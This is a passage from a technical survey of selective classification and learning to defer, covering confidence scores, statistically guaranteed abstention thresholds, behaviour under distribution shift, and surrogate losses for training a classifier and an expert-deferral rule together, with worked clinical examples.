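| DistilBERT | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |

On images, the combined scores clearly beat the softmax response, but the logit margin alone achieves more than four-fifths of the improvement without added overhead. On reviews, the margin is slightly worse than softmax, and the best combination gains only 0.3 points.

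Shin and Kim found the softmax response harder to beat. They compared 19 existing scores on five image networks, each under 77 conditions: 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, plus two collections of unusual images. On their main network, the softmax response beat the other 18 scores, with an excess AURC of 5.82%, compared with 27.05% for a nearest-neighbour distance that ignores the classifier's mistakes. They did not test the logit margin, so it is unclear whether it would have beaten the softmax response.

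Their own score, CANARY, supplements softmax with some of the information softmax misses. It removes the 512 main directions of variation from the image's features and measures how far the remainder lies from correctly classified training images with the predicted label. It then combines this distance with the softmax response, using a weight chosen on ordinary validation images. Excess AURC fell only from 5.82% to 5.78% on the main network, but it fell from 8.75% to 7.80% on EfficientNet-B4, where softmax ranked cases less well. Across all five networks, CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 conditions. It needs about 0.6 GB of stored features for the main network. It cannot detect an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong label.

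The softmax response is therefore a strong baseline, and the logit margin is worth trying before more complex scores. The best complex scores in both studies also build on the network's logits, and their extra benefit ranges from almost nothing to substantial. These comparisons cover only scores added to already trained networks, so they do not show whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation.

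The right order also depends on what the operator wants to improve. Lenders often judge a credit model by how well it ranks defaulters above reliable borrowers. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, abstain on a band of scores chosen to improve the ranking of the remaining applicants. In their experiments, this improved the ranking more than methods designed to raise accuracy did.

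### Language models that may decline

A language model can abstain by saying that it does not know or that a question lacks necessary information. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as questions with false premises or missing details. They measured how often each model abstained when it should have. Another language model judged the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts, even on mathematics and science. A prompt describing when to abstain helped. The tested models, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the numbers may not hold for current systems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025)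 found internal signs that reasoning models can recognize unsolvable problems, even though they often fail to decline them. This failure may come partly from how developers test models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four popular benchmarks give no credit for declining, so a model can score higher by guessing. But rewarding every refusal would encourage models to decline questions they could answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks, therefore measures both too much and too little abstention.

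## Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

Any score needs a threshold, and a sample of labelled cases only provides an estimate of the selective risk at each threshold. If a clinic tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the most coverage among those with an observed risk below 5%, it will tend to pick one whose observed risk is lower than its true risk. To account for this, methods with a statistical guarantee let the clinic set a risk limit $r^*$ and a failure probability $\delta$, then pick a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds $r^*$ with probability at most $\delta$.

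### Bounding the risk at one threshold

Suppose the clinic fixed its threshold in advance. Among its held-out cases, the classifier accepts 500 and gets 10 of them wrong, an observed risk of 2%. If the cases are independent draws from one population, the number of errors $k$ among $n$ accepted cases follows a binomial distribution. The exact upper bound $b$ on the true risk solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

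For $n=500$, $k=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the solution is about 3.4%. If the true risk were higher, a sample would have ten or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It equals the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta$(k+1,\,n-k)$ distribution, which a spreadsheet can calculate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses this form.

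| Accepted cases | 95% upper bound if 2% are wrong | 95% upper bound if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 3.4% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.30% |
| 5,000 | 2.4% | 0.06% |

With no errors, the equation reduces to $b = 1-\delta^{1/n}$, which is roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. After 50 correct answers in a row, the true risk could therefore still be above 5%. To show that the risk is at most 1%, a clinic needs at least 299 accepted cases, all of them correct.

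### Correcting for several attempts

To choose among thresholds, the clinic first sets aside labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier or design the score. It lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels, then calculates the upper bound for each. If each of five bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, so each bound has at most a 1% chance of being too low. Among the thresholds whose bound is at most $r^*$, the clinic keeps the one with the most coverage.

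Here is an invented example with 1,000 held-out cases and a risk limit of 5%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound, 1% failure | Upper bound, 5% failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 20 | 2.9% | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 28 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.60 | 900 | 43 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 6.1% |

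Based on observed risk alone, the clinic would choose a threshold of 0.60 and answer 90% of cases. With the Bonferroni correction, it chooses 0.80 and answers 70%. The bound holds even if the confidences aren't calibrated, though a poor confidence score reduces coverage.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced this kind of guarantee for deep networks. Its algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, sorts $m$ held-out cases by confidence and runs a binary search for the threshold. At each step, it lowers the threshold if the bound is below $r^*$ and raises it otherwise. The search tests about $\log_2 m$ thresholds, or 13 for 5,000 cases, and the algorithm divides $\delta$ by that number.

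Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\delta$ to 0.001 and tested the method on separate images. On CIFAR-10, with a risk limit of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a prediction counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. With a limit of 2%, the better of two networks answered 59% of test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. The test error was below the limit in all 38 settings they reported.

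Their printed bounds are less convincing. For the 1% limit on CIFAR-10, the published rates imply 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images. Solving the binomial equation for those counts, with $\delta=0.001$ split over 13 thresholds, gives an upper bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. The claim of 99.9% confidence therefore looks too strong, and the test errors are better evidence that the method works. The proof also treats each visited threshold as fixed in advance, although the binary search uses the labels to choose the next one.

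Fixing the whole grid of thresholds beforehand avoids that second problem. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) tests, for each threshold on such a grid, the null hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds $r^*$. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the risk were exactly $r^*$, and it is at most $\delta$ precisely when the binomial upper bound is at most $r^*$.

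This view also allows other corrections from clinical trial statistics. In fixed-sequence testing, the clinic tests the thresholds in order from the strictest, each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. It doesn't need to divide $\delta$, because the guarantee can fail only if the first threshold that is truly too risky passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. In the example, using bounds that each fail at most 5% of the time, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 pass and 0.60 fails. The clinic can therefore use 0.70 and answer 80% of cases, ten percentage points more than with Bonferroni.

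Angelopoulos and colleagues applied their framework to ImageNet with a risk limit of 0.15 and a failure probability of 0.1. They used 5,000 images to set the threshold and 45,000 to check it, and repeated this over 100 random splits. They considered thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, excluding those that accepted fewer than 25 images. The paper plots the resulting selective errors but doesn't report how many exceeded the limit. The choice of multiple-testing correction matters on such a fine grid. If 25 accepted images contain no errors, the p-value is $0.85^{25}$, or 0.017. That passes a fixed-sequence test at 0.1, but Bonferroni over 1,001 thresholds requires a p-value of at most about 0.0001, which takes at least 57 accepted images without an error.

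### An average over accepted cases

Selection with Guaranteed Risk and Learn then Test both aim for the same promise:

$$P(R_S \le r^*) \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability is over the draw of the calibration cases. With $\delta=0.05$, up to one in 20 clinics that follow the procedure may set a threshold that is too lenient without knowing it. The guarantee applies to the long-run average, so the error rate in a short run can still exceed the target. If the true selective risk is exactly 5%, about 38% of batches of 100 accepted cases will contain more than five errors.

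The guarantee also doesn't make any single answer safe, because a risk ceiling limits only the average. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 adds 100 cases, 8 of them wrong, and is still allowed under the 5% limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the guarantee can hold even if all the errors fall in one group of cases, defined for instance by race or sex. A patient whose film the system accepts therefore can't take 5% as their own chance of a wrong result.

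### Why the denominator causes trouble

Ordinary risk control bounds the average loss over all cases, so the number of cases in the average is fixed. Selective risk is the ratio $E[A\,L]/E[A]$, where $L$ is the loss and $A$ is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one. Moving the threshold changes both the numerator and the denominator. For one fixed threshold and the 0-1 loss, the binomial bound handles this by counting only the accepted cases. It does not handle losses that take values between 0 and 1, and it does not by itself guarantee a minimum coverage.

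Selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises. If the ten most confident cases include one error and the next ten include none, raising the threshold to accept only the first ten instead of all 20 doubles the observed risk from 5% to 10%. Many risk-control methods assume that risk moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk is also harder to estimate at low coverage, because it equals $E[A\,L]$ divided by coverage. If the clinic knows $E[A\,L]$ to within 0.01, it knows the selective risk to within 0.02 at a coverage of 0.5, but only to within 0.5 at a coverage of 0.02.

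The ratio causes a further problem for conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of labels large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate. These methods require exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases could swap places without changing any probabilities. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, which they revised in 2026, point out that selection destroys this symmetry if the calibration cases alone determine the acceptance threshold. They offer two ways out:

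- SCRC-T includes the new case's features when it calculates the acceptance threshold, which restores the symmetry but means recalculating for every new case. It promises that the expected loss on accepted cases is at most $r^*$, averaged over possible calibration samples. It gives no probability that one clinic's system stays within the limit.
- SCRC-I calculates its thresholds once. It bounds the numerator from above and the coverage from below, and promises a selective risk of at most $r^*$ with probability $1-\delta$.

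On CIFAR-10, with a coverage target of 70%, a risk limit of 10% and $\delta=0.05$, SCRC-I had an average risk of 9.6%, and its sets contained an average of 2.45 of the ten labels. On retinal photographs, the sets averaged 2.57 of five severity grades, so a clinician would still have much to decide. The 9.6% risk on CIFAR-10 is closer to the limit than SCRC-I's rule should allow. With 10,000 calibration images, the rule's safety margins would keep the risk on those images below about 7.7%, so the experiment appears to have used a weaker correction than the theorem requires. Xu and colleagues also describe a search for the acceptance threshold that gives the smallest sets, but they say their main theorem does not cover the result.

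Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid dividing by coverage. They test whether $E[A(L-r^*)] \le 0$, which is true exactly when the selective risk is at most $r^*$. Because $A(L-r^*)$ is zero for every rejected case, it varies little when coverage is low. A bound that uses the observed variance then needs a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{\phi}$ instead of $1/\phi$, where $\phi$ is the lowest coverage the operator will tolerate. If $\phi$ is 1%, the factor is 10 instead of 100.

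With 33,000 labelled ImageNet images and a risk limit of 5%, Yu and Liu's method certified 27.5% coverage for one network, while a standard bound that ignores the variance certified nothing. Much of that advantage comes from a weak baseline, because the standard bound used the minimum coverage of 1%. When Yu and Liu used the measured coverage instead, the standard bound also reached 27.5%, although it certified only 7 of the 35 candidate settings, compared with 21 for their method.

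### When the cases change

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same population as the calibration cases. A change in the case mix, which researchers call covariate shift, breaks that assumption even if the classifier is still just as accurate on each kind of case. In Heng and Soh's example, a model trained on photographs of cats has to label paintings of cats.

At the clinic's threshold of 0.80, suppose 90% of accepted films come from a fixed scanner, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% from a portable one, with an error rate of 20%. The selective risk is 2.9%. If the clinic starts visiting care homes and the portable scanner's share of accepted films rises to 30%, the selective risk becomes 6.7% and exceeds the 5% limit.

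Labels can change too. If the hospital starts to confirm diagnoses with a more sensitive test, some films that used to be labeled clear will be labeled as disease, although they look the same. A retrained classifier may also give the same film a different score, so that a threshold of 0.80 accepts different films. The clinic then has to calibrate again, preferably on new cases, because if the developers keep adjusting the system to the same calibration cases, those cases gradually become training data. Yu and Liu simulated a severe leak of this kind. In 1,000 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the system violated its guarantee in 24.8% of trials, compared with none when they kept the data separate.

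*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) found that thresholds set with the Clopper–Pearson bound broke the risk limit in 11–30% of runs under a controlled shift in the inputs. Calibrating on each group of cases separately and keeping the most cautious threshold reduced violations to 0–7%, but at a risk limit of 10%, certified coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Each group had only 200 calibration cases, and the hardest group determined the result. Even at a limit of 20%, a group needed about 39 accepted cases without an error to certify a threshold, which the hardest group rarely had. When thresholds were chosen by observed risk instead of the bound, the same group-by-group procedure still broke the limit in 20–23% of runs.

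Importance weighting gives up less coverage if the clinic knows how the mix of cases has changed. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to its frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. In the scanner example, portable films get a weight of 3 and the others about 0.78, and the weighted risk is the correct 6.7%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) explains that large weights require more calibration data and that capping them introduces bias. If the clinic has to estimate the weights, a guarantee must also account for errors in those estimates.

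*Certify or Refuse* (2026) uses unlabelled cases from the new population and assumes an upper limit on the weights. Its procedure either certifies a threshold or returns none, and a policy that rejects every case doesn't count as a success. Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare old and new inputs, along with weighting and adapting the model to the new data. Such a test can show the clinic that its guarantee has lapsed but can't provide a new one.

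A system may also avoid violations after a shift by luck. Yu and Liu applied a threshold set on ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs on which the network's accuracy was 10.9 points lower, and saw no violations in ten runs. They don't claim that this shows robustness, because the experiment had too few calibration images for their theorem, which doesn't cover shift anyway. With only ten runs, the same binomial bound also allows a true violation rate of up to 26%.

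Weighting and input tests both fail when the labels have changed, because the inputs still look the same. The clinic then needs newly labelled cases. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence and a single threshold, it needs at least 59 accepted cases, and 59 are enough only if the classifier gets all of them right.

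## Choosing between the model and one human expert

A certified limit on selective risk covers only the cases that the classifier answers, so it can't show whether handing over the others helps. The deferral loss counts the expert's errors too. With the 0-1 loss and a fee $c$ for each case the expert takes, it is

$$L(f,r) = E[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\neq Y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=0\} + (\mathbf{1}\{h(X,Z)\neq Y\} + c)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=1\}]$$

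If the fee is zero, this is one minus the system accuracy. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) also weights the expert's errors, so an operator can specify how much a mistake matters relative to the expert's time.

### The optimal rule

As in Chow's derivation, the best choice for each case is the one with the lower expected loss. That loss is $1-\max_k \eta_k(x)$ if the classifier gives its most probable label, and $1-P(h(X,Z)=Y \mid X=x)+c$ if the expert answers. The system should therefore defer when

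$$P(h(X,Z)=Y \mid X=x) - c \;\ge\; \max_k \eta_k(x).$$

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that when deferring carries no extra penalty, the optimal system defers if the expert's probability of being right on cases with features $x$ is at least the top posterior. Chow's rule instead compares the top posterior with a constant. Soen and colleagues give the optimal rule for a classifier that is already fixed and imperfect, which replaces the top posterior with the classifier's actual probability of being right on $x$.

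Suppose a programme handles three types of case, which the features are enough to tell apart.

| Type | Share of cases | Model right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 97% | 94% |
| B | 20% | 75% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 88% | 98% |

The model alone gets 90.8% of cases right, and the expert alone gets 90.0%. The table below shows what happens when they share the work.

| Cases the expert takes | System accuracy |
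|---|---|
| B | 89.8% |
| C | 92.8% |
| B and C | 91.8% |

If a system defers the fifth of cases on which the model is least confident, it defers type B. It then does worse than either the model or the expert alone, because the expert is even less accurate than the model on those cases. The optimal rule defers type C, where the model is fairly confident but the expert is ten points better. Deferring these cases is worthwhile as long as the fee is below 0.10.

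Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no fixed way of combining confidences can rule out this kind of failure. They consider rules that answer yes-or-no questions using the calibrated probabilities of two or more agents. Any such rule does worse than the least accurate agent on some population of cases, unless it essentially always follows the same agent.

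Following the more confident agent can be less accurate than relying on either agent alone, even when both are calibrated. Suppose there are 15 cases. On nine positive cases, both agents give a 90% chance of "positive". On four cases, one of them positive, both give 20%. The last two cases are negative. On one, the first agent gives 90% and the second gives 20%, and on the other these are reversed. Each agent alone gets 13 cases right, but following the more confident one gets only 12, because it picks the mistaken 90% on both of the last two cases. With records of both agents on the same cases, an operator could learn to answer "negative" whenever they disagree, and get 14 right.

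The theorem doesn't show how common such populations are. It also allows one exception, because a calibrated agent that is completely certain is always right and can safely overrule the other. Otherwise, a guarantee requires further assumptions or data on how the two agents' errors relate. Peng and colleagues cite learning to defer as one method that uses such data.

### Two early systems

Madras and colleagues built two versions of a deferring system. The simpler one applies the two-threshold rule from the X-ray example to an existing network's output and finds the thresholds by search. The other trains two networks together, a classifier and a rejector that sees both the features and the classifier's output. The rejector outputs a probability of deferring. During training, the system defers at random with that probability, then counts the loss of the classifier or the expert, whichever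 decided the case. After training, it defers whenever the probability is above 0.5. Only this version can learn that an expert is weak on a particular kind of case, because the two-threshold rule uses just the classifier's score.

Madras and colleagues had no records of real decision-makers' choices, so they simulated the expert with a network that saw one extra fact. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the task was to predict reoffending, and the simulated expert also knew whether the defendant had reoffended violently. Its error rate was 24%, compared with 29% for the baseline model. In another test, they made the expert less accurate than the model overall by flipping its predictions for younger defendants with 30% probability. At its best setting, the deferring system still beat both the expert and the model, and it was more accurate than a plain reject option at every deferral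 rate. But the COMPAS expert had an unrealistic advantage, because knowing that a defendant has reoffended violently gives away the answer, and no judge has that information when deciding on bail.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, used doctors' grades of retinal photographs to study the detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar, at a stage that needs a specialist. They trained a network to grade the photographs and then left it unchanged. For each image, one smaller network estimated how likely the doctors were to be wrong, and another estimated how likely the grading network was to be wrong. The estimate for doctors was trained using disagreement between doctors as a stand-in for error. The system then ranked images by the difference between the two estimates and sent doctors the images where their estimated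 advantage over the grading network was greatest.

The reference grades came from several doctors discussing each image. Individual doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% against these grades, the network about 4%, and the best division of the images between them about 3.5%. Doctors were more likely to be right than the network on only about 5% of images. Part of the improvement came from using the time saved for more readings of the remaining images, so the 3.5% doesn't measure the value of the ranking alone. Ranking by the grading network's own uncertainty also beat full automation and doctors alone, but by less. Ranking by the true error rates, which no working system could know, did much better than either, so Raghu and colleagues suggest that better error estimates might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

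### Why the classifier should change

Raghu and colleagues trained their grading network as if it would grade every image. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, this would do no harm. The optimal classifier picks the most probable label whether or not there is an expert, so only the rejector depends on the expert. But a real classifier may have to get worse on some cases to improve on others. Since its errors on deferred cases don't count, it should give up accuracy on those cases if doing so improves accuracy on the ones it keeps.

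Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. The classifier and the rejector are each limited to a straight line. A line can separate the labels well in the smaller group but not in the larger one, and a classifier trained on all cases will probably do poorly on both. The best solution is to fit the classifier to the smaller group and use the rejector's line to divide the groups. Suppose the larger group makes up 60% of cases, and the rejector sends all of it to the expert. If the classifier trained on all cases is right on 70% of the smaller group, and one fitted to that group alone is right on 95%, system accuracy rises from 88% to 98% when the fitted classifier is used.

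The test of this idea used 200 simulated trials, each with random group sizes, ten features, and 1,000 training cases. The baseline trained one linear model to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert would be right, then used whichever of the classifier and the expert had the higher estimated probability of being right. Training the classifier and rejector together was 6.39 percentage points more accurate on average, with a 95% interval of 3.71 to 9.06. Joint training did about as well as an oracle that knew each case's group.

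This result depended on the training loss. The version that beat the baseline left out the true label whenever the expert was right, so the classifier could concentrate on the expert's mistakes. Two other versions still trained the classifier to fit all the labels, and they only matched the baseline. Mozannar and Sontag had proved that one of these two gives the optimal rule when the model class is unlimited. Training the two parts together is therefore not enough to beat the baseline if the loss still makes the classifier fit cases that it will hand over to the expert.

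*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) gives a more general condition under which the classifier should change. At the best parameters for full automation, the average gradient of the loss over all cases is zero. If the average over the deferred cases is not zero, the average over the remaining cases can't be zero either, because the two have to cancel out. A small change in the parameters will then lower the loss on the cases the model keeps.

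How much there is to gain depends on how flexible the classifier is. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which a model class can assign two labels in every possible combination. Let $d_f$ and $d_r$ be the VC dimensions of the classifier and rejector classes, and let $\Delta$ be the extra system error from training the classifier first, under the least favourable data and expert. For the best choice of classes with these dimensions,

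$$\frac{1}{d_f+1} \le \Delta \le \frac{d_r}{d_f}.$$

If $d_f$ is 1,000 and $d_r$ is 20, the worst-case loss is between 0.1 and 2 percentage points. If both are 20, it is at least 4.8 points, and the upper bound of 100 points is uninformative. The upper bound doesn't apply to every pair of classes, so it can't guarantee that a particular large network loses little. But in a CIFAR-10 experiment with a simulated expert, the advantage of joint training shrank as Charusaie and colleagues enlarged the classifier.

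Limited data can have a similar effect. In Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 experiments, training together beat training separately by about one point on average with the full training set. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew half the classes, the gain was nearly eight points (70.1% against 62.3%). They attribute this partly to the baseline having to train two networks instead of one. On a hate-speech task with a simulated expert biased against one dialect, the two approaches scored almost the same, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

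*Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) compared a fixed model with a jointly trained one on CAMELYON16, a set of tissue images for detecting the spread of breast cancer. Joint training cut the model's error rate from 29% to zero in the group of images that contained most of the human errors. It reduced the total loss by only 2%, because the joint model did worse on other images.

### One stage or two

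One-stage training fits the classifier and rejector together and needs the features, the true label and the expert's answer for each training case. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces this approach to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri's work on separate rejectors. Two-stage training first fits the classifier using only features and labels, then learns when to defer without changing the classifier. Raghu and colleagues used this design.

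Two-stage training is the practical choice when a hospital can't retrain the classifier it bought, or when it has few expert answers. Charusaie and colleagues found that two-stage training beat one-stage training on CIFAR-10 when most training images had no expert answer, because the classifier could still learn from all the images. Pretraining the one-stage system on the images without expert answers narrowed the gap but didn't close it when expert answers were scarce.

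*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes further drawbacks of one-stage training, using online fraud detection as an example. Analysts may review only 5% of purchases, so most cases have no human answer. Analysts also use the model's score as advice, but a classifier that has specialised in the other cases gives poor advice on the ones they review. If the analysts become unavailable, the classifier has to decide cases it never learned to handle. In the two-group example, it would have to label the larger group with a line fitted to the smaller one.

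One-stage training makes most sense when the classifier has to be small, every training case has an expert answer, and the expert will reliably be available. Even then, the best pair of classifier and rejector can be hard to find. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) created data on which a linear classifier and a linear rejector could together make no errors. None of the earlier methods it tested, one-stage or two-stage, found a pair that came close. The paper's new training loss did, but on real datasets the paper describes it only as competitive with the best existing method. The paper also offers a compromise, an extra loss term that trains the classifier on every label, including those of deferred cases.

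### What the expert knows and the model doesn't

An expert who sees only the classifier's features can't beat the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible with those features. If such an expert predicts label $k$, the prediction is right with probability $\eta_k(x)$, which is never more than the top posterior. There are therefore two reasons to defer: the classifier is worse than the Bayes-optimal one, or the expert has information the features don't include. More training data and a larger model can remove the first reason but not the second. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) notes that an expert with extra knowledge can outperform even the Bayes-optimal classifier.

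The rejector doesn't have the extra information either, so it has to rely on the expert's average accuracy over cases that look the same without it. Suppose a radiologist is right on 98% of a certain kind of film when an earlier film is available and on 60% when it isn't, and each situation is equally common. The radiologist's average is 79%. If the classifier is right on 75% of these films in both situations, the system will defer them all. If the rejector also had a record of whether an earlier film existed, it could defer only the cases that have one and raise accuracy from 79% to 86.5%. The hospital wouldn't need to give the model the earlier film itself.

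If the model is more accurate than the expert on every kind of case the rejector can distinguish, the optimal rule never defers. In the example with three types, this would happen if the model's accuracy on type C rose from 88% to 99%. The expert would then decide no cases, despite being right on 98% of type C cases. A hospital may still want a person to decide, for instance because patients prefer it or because automated mistakes are harder to find and correct, but the 0-1 loss does not account for these reasons.

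Raghu and colleagues multiply the loss from the model's errors by a factor $\lambda$. With no fee for deferring, the system defers when the expert's error probability is at most $\lambda$ times the model's. In the original example, the expert would take type B once $\lambda$ reached 1.2, and type A once it reached 2. Even a very large $\lambda$ need not send every case to a person. In the test data, the network made no errors on the 44% of retinal images that their ranking placed first for automation, so there was no observed loss for $\lambda$ to multiply.

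## Loss functions that train the classifier and the rejector together

One-stage training of neural networks uses gradient descent, which lowers the loss through many small parameter changes. The deferral loss counts errors, and a small parameter change usually changes no decision, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. Much of the theory concerns whether minimising the surrogate also leads to the right decisions.

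### Minimising the errors directly

Mozannar and colleagues show that minimising the errors themselves is hard even for very simple models. A linear classifier and a linear rejector each divide the cases with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Even when some such pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can be relied on to find a pair with an error rate noticeably below 50%, unless two classes of problems called NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Without deferral, linear programming solves the corresponding problem in polynomial time by finding a separating line.

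The proof uses an expert who always answers "negative". The system answers "positive" only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier labels it positive, so the positive cases lie in the intersection of two half-spaces. Earlier work had shown that learning such an intersection is hard, and a fast algorithm for deferral would also solve that problem. This is a worst-case result, so typical hospital data may be easier.

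For linear models and moderate amounts of data, an exact solution is still possible. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier is wrong on training case $i$, $r_i$ be 1 if the system defers it, and $m_i$ be 1 if the expert is wrong on it. The number of system errors is

$$\sum_i \left[(1-r_i)\,t_i + r_i m_i\right].$$

The product $(1-r_i)\,t_i$ is hard for solvers to handle. Because both variables are 0 or 1, it equals $\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)$, and Mozannar and colleagues use this to write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. A commercial solver can then find the exact minimum. An operator can also add a constraint such as $\sum_i r_i \le 0.2n$, which limits the expert to a fifth of the $n$ training cases.

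In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, the lowest achievable test error was 7.5%. The integer program reached 11.2%, and the best earlier method reached 21.4%. Because the program minimises errors on the training cases, it can fit noise in them. It also takes longer to run as the number of training cases grows.

For larger problems, a surrogate is the practical choice. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the deferral loss. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Such a model can choose its outputs separately for each $x$, so to prove consistency it is enough to find the best outputs for one $x$ at a time.

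Bayes consistency doesn't limit the damage when training stops short of the minimum. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, also use a stronger guarantee, the H-consistency bound. For unrestricted functions it has the form

$$\text{excess deferral loss} \le \Gamma(\text{excess surrogate loss}),$$

where "excess" means the distance above the minimum and $\Gamma(0)=0$. If $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt t$, for instance, a surrogate loss within 0.01 of its minimum puts the system's error rate within ten percentage points of the best possible. For a restricted model class, both sides gain a term that reflects what the class cannot represent.

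### Deferral as one more label

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as an extra label. The network has one score $g_k(x)$ for each of the $K$ labels and another, $g_\perp(x)$, for deferral. A softmax over all $K+1$ scores gives the outputs $p_1,\dots,p_K,p_\perp$, and the system takes the action with the largest output. For a case with true label $y$ and expert answer $h$, the loss is

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y - \mathbf{1}\{h=y\}\log p_\perp.$$

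If the expert is wrong, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards a high output for the true label. If the expert is right, the loss also rewards a high output for deferral.

To find the best outputs for one $x$, let $\pi$ be the probability that the expert is right given $x$. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log p_k - \pi\log p_\perp.$$

The weights $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K,\pi$ sum to $1+\pi$. A weighted sum of this form is smallest when the outputs are proportional to the weights, so

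$$p_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+\pi}, \qquad p_\perp = \frac{\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

Dividing by $1+\pi$ doesn't change which number is largest, so the system defers exactly when $\pi$ exceeds the top posterior, which matches the optimal rule. With posteriors of 0.7 and 0.3 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.389, 0.167 and 0.444, and the system defers.

The loss is convex in the scores. With logarithms to base 2, it is also never smaller than the deferral loss, because whenever the system makes an error, some other output is at least as large as $p_y$, so $p_y$ is at most 1/2 and $-\log_2 p_y$ is at least 1. To use it, a developer only has to add one output to an existing network and replace its loss.

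### Why the mixture loss compares the wrong quantities

The joint training that Madras and colleagues proposed weights each party's loss by the probability that it decides the case. Mozannar and Sontag study a version for several labels:

$$L_{mix} = -w_0\log p_y + w_1\mathbf{1}\{h\neq y\}, \qquad w_0+w_1=1.$$

Here the softmax covers only the $K$ labels, and $w_1$ is the rejector's weight on the expert. This is a mixture-of-experts loss, in which a gate divides the cases between two predictors, one of which is fixed.

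The label outputs that minimize the mixture loss equal the posteriors, but the classifier's and expert's losses are on different scales. The classifier's expected loss is the entropy $-\sum_k\eta_k\log\eta_k$, while the expert's is the probability of error. Suppose the posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1 and the expert is wrong 20% of the time. The classifier is wrong on 10% of these cases, so it should answer. But its entropy is 0.325 with natural logarithms, which exceeds 0.2, so deferring gives the lower mixture loss, and the loss is not Bayes-consistent.

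The opposite happened on CIFAR-10, where Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who recognised the first $k$ of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. The table gives system accuracy in percent. The network alone reached 90.5%. "Separate training" means training one network to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert is right.

| Classes the expert knows | Expert alone | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy, $\alpha=0.5$ | Separate training | Mixture loss |
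|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 90.4 |
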